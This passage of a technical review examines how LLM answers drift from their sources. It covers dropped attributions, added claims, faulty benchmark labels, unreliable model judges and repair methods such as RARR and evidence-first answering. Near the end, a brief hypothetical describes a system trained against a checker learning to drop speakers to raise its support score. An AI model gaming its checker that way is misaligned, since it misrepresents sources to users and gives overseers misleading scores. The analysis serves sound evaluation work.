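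A detector trained on incomplete labels can also miss the kinds of errors that the annotators missed. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, caught only 54.5% of the faulty answers under the new labels, although 90.7% of the answers it flagged were faulty.

The new labels may also be incomplete, because the audit could not reveal errors that both the model and the original annotators had missed. The same researchers built the checker they tested on these labels, so the test was not independent. The checker, also called RT4CHART, found 89% of the faulty answers to questions and 83% of the faulty summaries. On RAGTruth++, a separate relabelling of 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries by other people, it found only 72%. That project raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than more careful checking, so the checker's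 lower score may partly reflect disagreement over what counts as an error.

Yu and colleagues also admit that their checker may miss shifts in certainty. It can treat a hedged source and a firmer answer as equivalent when both discuss the same thing. The checker is instructed to preserve words such as "may" when it splits an answer into claims, but this is evidently not enough if the judge then overlooks them.

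### Wrong labels and doubtful ones

Some labels are plainly wrong, and others concern cases on which careful readers disagree. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds in 1,749 claims from 14 datasets. (This is a different team from the Seo and colleagues who tested web citations.) Four language models judged each claim. When at least one disagreed with the human label, three more models assessed its reasoning, and the researchers reread the 344 claims for which those models found the reasoning sound.

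The label was wrong in 117 of these cases and ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 68. Wrong labels make up 6.7% of the whole set, and ambiguous ones make up 9.1%. The researchers warn against applying the combined 16% to the original datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the claims first and did not reread all of them.

The most common source of ambiguity was missing context. Others were vague wording, rounding and background knowledge. For example, one claim called a football club the "Red Devils" where the document said "United", and a reader who doesn't know Manchester United's nickname might reject it. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases they reread.

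Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed which checkers looked best. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, behind three larger models that it had previously beaten. The procedure may have contributed, because the team reread only claims on which a language model's verdict differed from the label. Mistakes that people and models shared therefore stayed in the labels, which favours checkers whose verdicts resemble those models'. The ranking excluded the four models used to select the claims but included similar ones.

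The cleaned set is also a poor test of subtle drift because the team had first used a model to discard claims that were subjective or unclear out of context. When they tried the filter on 100 claims from RAGTruth, only 15 passed. Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the kinds of claims in which drift is hard to judge, including "a landmark study" and similar descriptions, and statements with an unclear speaker. Even on the remaining claims, the models made 68 clear mistakes, 47% of which involved missing a fine detail of the claim.

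### News retold as summaries and stories

Unlike these studies, the one by Park and colleagues separately counted claims that were no longer attributed to their speaker. Three small models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised 2,000 news articles at a little over half their original length. They also retold 1,926 of the articles as stories of about 200 words, from the viewpoint of a narrator such as a victim, a journalist or a neighbour. The two models that had not written a text then judged it for six kinds of distortion.

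Two of these distortions match the failures discussed here. Attribution stripping presents a sourced claim as plain fact, for example by dropping "police said". Information injection adds facts or evaluations that the article lacks. Three others change who appears responsible for an event, as when "The army burned the village" becomes "The village burned". The sixth omits important content.

| Distortion | Summaries | Stories |
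|---|---|---|
| Attribution stripping | 44.9% ± 24.5 | 34.0% ± 13.8 |
| Information injection | 41.7% ± 31.7 | 54.6% ± 26.2 |
| Person responsible disappears | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 8.3% ± 6.8 |
| Cause and effect come apart | 2.4% ± 1.3 | 16.9% ± 13.6 |

The figures after the ± signs show how far the three judges differed. For the first two distortions, they differed so much that the averages are weak evidence of how often the models drifted. Comparing the columns is also risky, because the judges counted every distortion in a summary as a fault but could excuse one in a story if it suited the narrator. They excused about a third overall.

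The paper's subtitle refers to distortions that "source-agreement metrics miss", but Park and colleagues tested only two existing kinds of measure. Neither was a word-overlap score, an embedding score or a support checker.

The first check searched for contradictions claim by claim. Among 1,445 stories about disasters, crimes and other serious events, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article. At least one judge found distorted responsibility in 34% of those 562, but both judges found it in only 27, or about 5%. "The village burned" does not contradict "The army burned the village", so a search for contradictions misses the omission of the army.

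The second measure was the share of verbs in the passive voice, which can hide who did something. It was 6.5% in the stories and 13.5% in the articles, even though the stories left out the person responsible more often than the summaries did. The measure misses sentences like "The village burned," which omits who burned it but is in the active voice.

Neither test included attribution stripping or information injection. A search for contradictions would probably miss many cases of both, since removing an attribution or adding information doesn't have to contradict the article. A support checker applies a stricter standard, but this study does not show how often it would fail on them.

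Answering from documents is much more like writing the summaries than the stories, because users don't ask a search assistant for a vivid account in the voice of a bereaved relative. In the summaries, distorted responsibility was rare, but the judges often reported stripped attributions and added information. Each summary drew on a single article, with no question to answer and no citations to supply, so these rates may not apply to retrieval-grounded answers.

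### How far to trust a model judge

Because labelling is slow, many studies now rely on language models as judges. Tamber and colleagues compared several of these judges with people, using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts. Guessing scores 50%. On RAGTruth's summaries, the best judge scored 85.1% against the original labels. On FaithBench, no judge with ordinary instructions scored above 68.8%.

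The FaithJudge method reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with people's labels. It still passed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had marked as containing unwanted text (19%), and it flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. More examples made it better at finding errors, with a slight rise in false alarms. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but a live system rarely has nine labelled answers to the question a user has just asked.

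General examples can help too. When Seo and colleagues gave judges nine worked examples unrelated to the claims under test, nearly all the judges improved. OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 out of 100. The judges in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but measuring their accuracy still relies on labels with the faults described above.

Judges might also favour their own answers, or those of related models. Tamber and colleagues found no clear sign of this in a small comparison of three judges. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most faithful, while Gemini ranked itself second, behind o3-mini. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a judge could still overlook the kind of error it tends to make. Using other models as judges, as Park and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

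Using several judges does not make a check reliable if they apply different standards. In Park and colleagues' study, pairs of judges disagreed about 35% of the time on the group of distortions that includes stripped attributions and added information. The judges in the clinical study also differed over how many claims were overstated. Majority voting did not help in Tamber and colleagues' study, where two panels of judges scored 80.7% and 80.2% on FaithBench, below o3-mini alone.

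People also struggle with the cases that divide judges. Three of the Park paper's authors relabelled 50 of them, and all three agreed on only 15. Their agreement was modest on whether a distortion had occurred (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly worse than chance on whether the narrator's viewpoint excused it. Retrieval-grounded answers have no narrator, but deciding whether an addition is helpful or misleading calls for a similar judgement.

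### One number on a leaderboard

Vectara's widely used public leaderboard reduces all of this to one hallucination rate per model. Vectara, which sells retrieval systems and a hallucination detector, launched a new version of the leaderboard in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles and is told to use only the given text and not to infer. The company's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%.

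Like other single scores, these rates do not separate erosion from expansion, so the ranking is little help to a newsroom worried about answers that omit who made a claim, or a hospital worried about answers that add doses not in the source.

The detector probably misses many faults as well. When Yu and colleagues ran Vectara's detector with the same cut-off on RAGTruth++, every answer it flagged was faulty, but it found only 27% of the faulty answers. On their own labels, it found 61%.

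Mistakes of this kind can change how models rank as well as lower every model's rate. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, compared the company's earlier leaderboard with human labels for ten models. The leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs opposite to the human labels, while FaithJudge did so for six. The comparison put Vectara's detector at a disadvantage because FaithBench's articles were chosen based on disagreements among detectors, including Vectara's.

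### What a high faithfulness score is worth

Suppose a checker passes 95% of a system's answers. How many are really faithful depends on the checker's own error rates. If p is the true share of faulty answers, r the share of faulty answers that the checker catches, and f the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake, the share it flags is

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and so

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

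Suppose a checker flags 5% of answers and raises no false alarms. If it catches 90% of faulty answers, about 5.6% of all answers are faulty. If it catches 27%, as Vectara's detector did on RAGTruth++, the figure is about 19%. Catch and false-alarm rates vary so much between datasets that a team can't rely on those from a published test. It can estimate its own by labelling a sample of its answers, including some that the checker passed.

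The rates will also differ by type of fault. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported additions but only 10% of dropped attributions. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 contain an unsupported addition and another 50 drop an attribution, so the checker flags 45. An update then halves the additions and doubles the dropped attributions. The checker now flags 30 answers, and the share that pass rises from 95.5% to 97%, even though the number of faulty answers rose from 100 to 125.

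A high score from a decent checker is reasonable evidence that answers contain few blatant inventions, but much weaker evidence that they preserve speakers and hedges, because most of the label sets behind these checkers do not count those losses separately. A team can measure this weakness by removing speakers and hedges from faithful answers and counting how many of the altered answers the checker flags. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on the share of real errors the checker catches.

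Human readers are most needed where the source reports someone's opinion, hedges a claim or reasons about what might follow. They should also check descriptions such as "landmark" or "widely accepted", and any case on which two judges disagree. This takes time, and Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per claim. It is better to ask readers specifically who made the claim in the source, how confidently they made it, and which words in the answer have no counterpart there. The gaps in RAGTruth's original labels suggest that a general request to look for errors is not enough.

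## Preventing and repairing drift

Careful human checking takes minutes per claim, so developers try to prevent drift as the model writes or repair it before anyone reads the answer. Most of their remedies target unsupported sentences and bad citations. Few studies have measured whether a remedy also preserves hedges and the attribution of claims to their speakers.

### Changing the instructions

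The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues reran their clinical test on all 14 models after changing one instruction. They had originally asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage" to back each claim, and in the rerun they asked for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes". The table shows the percentage of all claims that were fully supported by genuine quotes.

| Model | Original prompt | New prompt | Change |
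|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3 | 78.6 | +18.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1 | 54.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 45.8 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 88.2 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.3 | 47.7 | +11.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 | 88.6 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0 | 82.3 | +10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.4 | 46.4 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 68.7 | +9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 82.7 | +9.1 |
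| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | +6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 21.1 | 25.8 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8 | 67.9 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.2 | 8.3 | −4.8 |

The average gain is 9.1 percentage points, but this slightly overstates the improvement because the original figures come from the first of three runs, which was the lowest for most models. Against the average of the three runs, the mean gain is 7.4 points, and Claude Opus 5 gains 12.8. GPT-4.1 mini got worse because it attached genuine quotes to only 21% of its claims, down from 36%.

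Even the best model still left 11% of its claims without full support, and Claude Opus 5 left 46%. The quotes also became 27% longer on average, which suggests that the models mainly chose fuller quotes rather than writing more cautious claims. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether additions or overstatements became rarer, so the test shows that a prompt can make answers easier to verify, but not that it reduces drift.

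An instruction against erosion would have to mention speakers and hedges. In Kwon's study, the closest test of this, telling a memory system to preserve the speaker's certainty sharply reduced the harm from hearsay. An instruction against expansion would tell the model to report when the documents lack an answer, as the clinical prompt did.

### Choosing the evidence first

Evidence-first methods, such as the one Slobodkin and colleagues built, have the model select passages and plan its sentences around them before it writes. This limits unsupported additions in three ways. A program discards any selected passage that it cannot find in the documents, each sentence has evidence before the model writes it, and the model has less need to fill space with other material.

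Human raters compared this approach with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. The version they rated combined the planning and writing steps.

| | Citing whole documents | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Long answers: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Long answers: helpfulness out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
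| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Long answers do benefit, but much less than the automatic scores suggested. The automatic checker scored the whole-document method at 49.8%, nearly 38 points below the human rating. It may have handled citations of over 2,000 tokens poorly, and the two evaluations may have treated uncited sentences differently. The clearest gain is in checking time, which fell by 40% or more on both tasks, but the method that achieved this is slower and needs several model calls per answer.

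The raters found 109 sentences without full support, about 42% of which had partial support. The details missing from a selected passage were often in the same source sentence or an adjacent one. The method marks the selected passages but leaves the surrounding text visible to the model, which can still use it. Extending the selected passages to full sentences improved the automatic support score.

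Selecting full sentences should also help with attribution erosion, though Slobodkin and colleagues did not test this. If the selection step picks "the bridge may be unsafe after the flood" but leaves out "The minister said", a writer that follows the selection closely will omit the attribution, and a checker that compares the written sentence with the selected words will not detect the omission. If the article names the minister several sentences earlier, even a full sentence is not enough, and the system needs to store the speaker's name with the passage.

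*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of evidence-first answering, in which a system answers questions about computational linguistics papers only with passages copied from them. The system cannot add words, but it can still cut a qualification from the edge of a passage. Choosing the right words is also difficult. On 100 pairs of queries and text chunks, the best selector had an F1 of 53.6 out of 100 against the words that the researchers had highlighted, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The disagreement is partly due to the task, since the researchers themselves found the choice subjective. They kept only one 92-character sentence from a 4,700-character description, but three quarters of another text.

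Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, check the evidence before the final answer rather than limiting what the model reads. Their system works as follows:

1. The model drafts a cited answer from all the passages, and an entailment model discards any statement that the cited passages do not entail.
2. The model judges whether each passage is useful, and answers the question again from each useful passage alone.
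3. The entailment model checks these new statements, and the system attaches the passage number to each one that passes.
4. The model merges the surviving statements into a readable answer.

In tests on five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Qian and colleagues report significantly better citations and about the same answer correctness. The entailment check should remove many additions. It should also catch a lost hedge if the entailment model detects the difference, but it deletes the statement instead of restoring the hedge. The fourth step, merging, is a weak point because the model rewrites the verified statements with access to the original passages, and the system does not check the result. The rewrite could therefore drop a "may" that survived the first three steps.

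### Repairing the citation alone

Sometimes an answer is sound but its citations are incomplete. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes this problem, which it calls citation failure, from response failure, where the answer itself is unsupported. Its example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is response failure, because no citation can support the answer. If it gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, that is citation failure, because the reader cannot confirm that Kinshasa is the capital.

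The two problems need opposite treatment. A system that deletes every sentence with inadequate citations would lose the correct date. In the clinical study, most claims that looked unsupported had backing elsewhere in the retrieved sections, so deleting them would have removed mostly sound advice.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions with known answers and supporting documents, giving the models about 20 documents per question, including distractors. They measured what share of the necessary documents each model cited on the questions it answered correctly. When one document was enough, nearly every model with more than three billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of them and Llama 3.3 70B cited 49%. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out earlier documents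 in the chain.

To recover the missing links, the researchers combined three kinds of evidence about each document:

- **The model's own citations**, weighted by the probability it gave them.
- **Attention**, the internal values that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A document scores highly if the tokens of the answer draw heavily on it.
- **Search scores**, which measure how well the document matches the question and answer together.

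The system ranks the documents by a weighted sum of these scores, with weights set using training examples, and cites the top few. The table gives average citation scores over six datasets. On four, the score is the share of necessary documents cited, and on the other two it is the share of statements that an automatic checker found supported.

| Model | Its own citations | All methods combined |
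|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.8 | 81.3 |

These gains probably overstate what a live system would achieve. On the first four datasets, the test allowed one more citation than the question needed, and the score did not penalise the extra one. The combined method always used the full allowance, while unaided models tended to cite too few documents. A live system would also have to guess how many documents each sentence needs. The attention scores require access to a model's internals, so users of closed models can combine only the other two kinds of evidence.

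Better citations fix one form of erosion, the lost citation, and help show whether an apparent addition has a source. They don't correct the wording. If a minister said that a bridge was unsafe, an answer that states "The bridge is unsafe" as fact is still wrong, even if it links to the minister's remark.

### Editing the answer to fit the evidence

RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is an early general method for revising a model's text to match evidence. A language model first writes questions that cover each point in the text, and the system searches the web for a short passage that answers each one. The model then checks whether the text and the passage give the same answer. If they disagree, it edits the text as lightly as possible, and the system rejects very large edits. The reader receives the revised text with up to five passages of evidence.

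In one case, the text stated that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. The evidence gave the date as November 2015, and RARR changed only the year. EFEC, an older editor trained on single sentences, cut the passage to "The 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014." The evidence fully supports that sentence, but the edit removed most of the original information.

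Human ratings show the same trade-off on a larger scale. "Support" is the average share of fully supported sentences before and after editing, and "intent kept" is the share of revisions that completely preserved the original's purpose.

| Text | RARR: support | RARR: intent kept | EFEC: support | EFEC: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35% → 43% | 90% | 35% → 48% | 16% |
| Chains of reasoning | 25% → 32% | 93% | 25% → 52% | 6% |
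| Dialogue | 13% → 28% | 96% | 13% → 49% | 40% |

Even after RARR's modest gains, most sentences lack full support, partly because the language models wrote the original texts without any documents and the texts needed many fixes. But RARR also edits only when it finds a disagreement, and most drift does not contradict the source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. An invented closure would stay in the text if the article never mentioned one. A missing attribution could also go uncorrected unless one of RARR's questions was about who made the claim.

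Removing RARR's disagreement test is no solution, because the editor can then make unsupported changes. In one example, it changed a sentence about starfish arriving on ocean currents to say they arrived in ships' ballast water, because the retrieved passage discussed ballast water and other species. Even a justified edit can make the text inconsistent. RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

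For a retrieval-grounded answer, the editor should search the documents the model received rather than search the web. Otherwise the revised answer may be faithful to a page the user never chose.

### Flagging what the system cannot repair

Goo and colleagues' 2026 system for scientific answers corrects citations without changing the sentences. A small checker with three billion parameters tests whether the cited passage supports each sentence. If it doesn't, the system looks for another supplied passage that does and moves the citation there. If it finds none, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

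One sentence in the tests stated that unsupervised fine-tuning may need further alignment to perform well. The system flagged the sentence because the cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval, and no other passage supported the claim. Most of the correctly flagged sentences had no better source among the documents, which limits how often moving a citation can help.

On 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages, the checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. Overall, the two separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so they differed mainly in strictness.

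At these rates, flagging rejected sentences is safer than deleting them. If GPT-4o checked an answer with 90 supported sentences and 10 unsupported ones, deleting every sentence it rejected would remove about 9 of the unsupported sentences and 49 of the supported ones. Real answers seem easier to check than the test claims. A stricter checker, which rejected 75% of the supported claims in the test, flagged at most about 18% of citations in real answers.

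Goo and colleagues let the operator choose what share of unsupported citations to catch. They run the checker on *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of such citations, they set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.10, k is 90, so the system flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being caught, provided that it is drawn from the same population as the labelled ones.

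That condition is hard to meet. The labelled examples paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. The threshold caught 90% of other examples like these, but only 37% of harder ones, where people had judged that a relevant passage did not support the claim. Drifted answers resemble the harder cases. At this setting, the system flagged only 3% to 6% of citations from two research assistants, but a threshold that caught 90% of the harder cases would flag more. Goo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with labelled examples from the system in use and warn against relying on it alone where safety is at stake.

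They also did not test separately for answers that drop a claim's speaker or its hedge. A team that wants to catch these errors should include both kinds among the labelled examples, and probably set a separate threshold for each.

### Repairing two sentences

An editor can't tell from an "unsupported" verdict what to change. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, has a separate "partially supported" verdict for small overstatements, missing nuance and changes of scope. This is more useful because such sentences usually need rewording rather than deletion.

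Suppose the source is again "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood," and the answer reads "The bridge is unsafe after the flood." The editor has to find the passage, restore both the speaker and the hedge, and check the new sentence as a whole. A full repair would be "According to the minister, the bridge may be unsafe after the flood." Restoring only the speaker would still overstate what the minister said.

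Suppose the answer reads "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood and will close." The right repair depends on what the other documents contain.

| Evidence about a closure | Repair |
|---|---|
| None | Delete "and will close" |
| A council notice announces that the bridge will close on Monday | End the minister's sentence at "flood", then add "The council says it will close on Monday" and cite the notice |
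| A council notice says that a closure is under consideration | End the minister's sentence at "flood", then add "The council is considering closing it" and cite the notice |

Changing "will close" to "may close" does not fix the claim if the documents never mention a closure, because the weaker claim is also unsupported. If the possibility would help the reader, the answer can present it as background: "Unsafe bridges sometimes close, but the article does not mention a closure."

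### What the remedies cost

A strict system refuses to answer more often. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that accepts a finding only if its quotes match the source and a second check confirms that they cover the whole claim. It allows only direct and numerical inferences, and gives no verdict if nothing passes. These rules would block most expansion, but they might also block a sound conclusion that draws on two documents. Loosening the rules has a drawback too, as Ren found when a prompt that reduced refusals in a clinical app also increased unsupported additions.

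Answers can also become shorter and less useful, which a precision score does not measure. EFEC's one-sentence summaries were better supported than RARR's revisions, and Santillana's results show that the most precise model may leave out much of what matters. Developers should therefore also check how many of the necessary facts remain after each repair.

Restoring every attribution can clutter the prose. Instead of repeating "according to the minister" in five consecutive sentences, an answer can cover them all with one introduction, such as "The minister listed five worries." Hedging can also be overdone, since adding "may" to every sentence misreports the firm claims and makes it impossible to tell which claims were tentative in the source.

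A more serious risk is that a system learns to score well on its checker instead of representing its sources accurately. Suppose a checker ignores speakers and a developer rewards answers for high support scores and brevity. Deleting "The minister said" would then save three words without lowering the support score, so training would encourage erosion while the scores improved. Goo and colleagues leave this kind of optimisation to future work.

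Milder forms of the problem can affect research results. On two datasets, Buchmann and Gurevych used support scores from automatic checkers to set the weights of their combined method, then graded it with automatic checkers too. Qian and colleagues filter statements with an entailment model and score citations using ALCE's approach, which also relies on entailment. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be agreement between similar models. A fairer test would use a checker that was not used to build the system, and would also have people compare every speaker and hedge in a sample of answers with the source.
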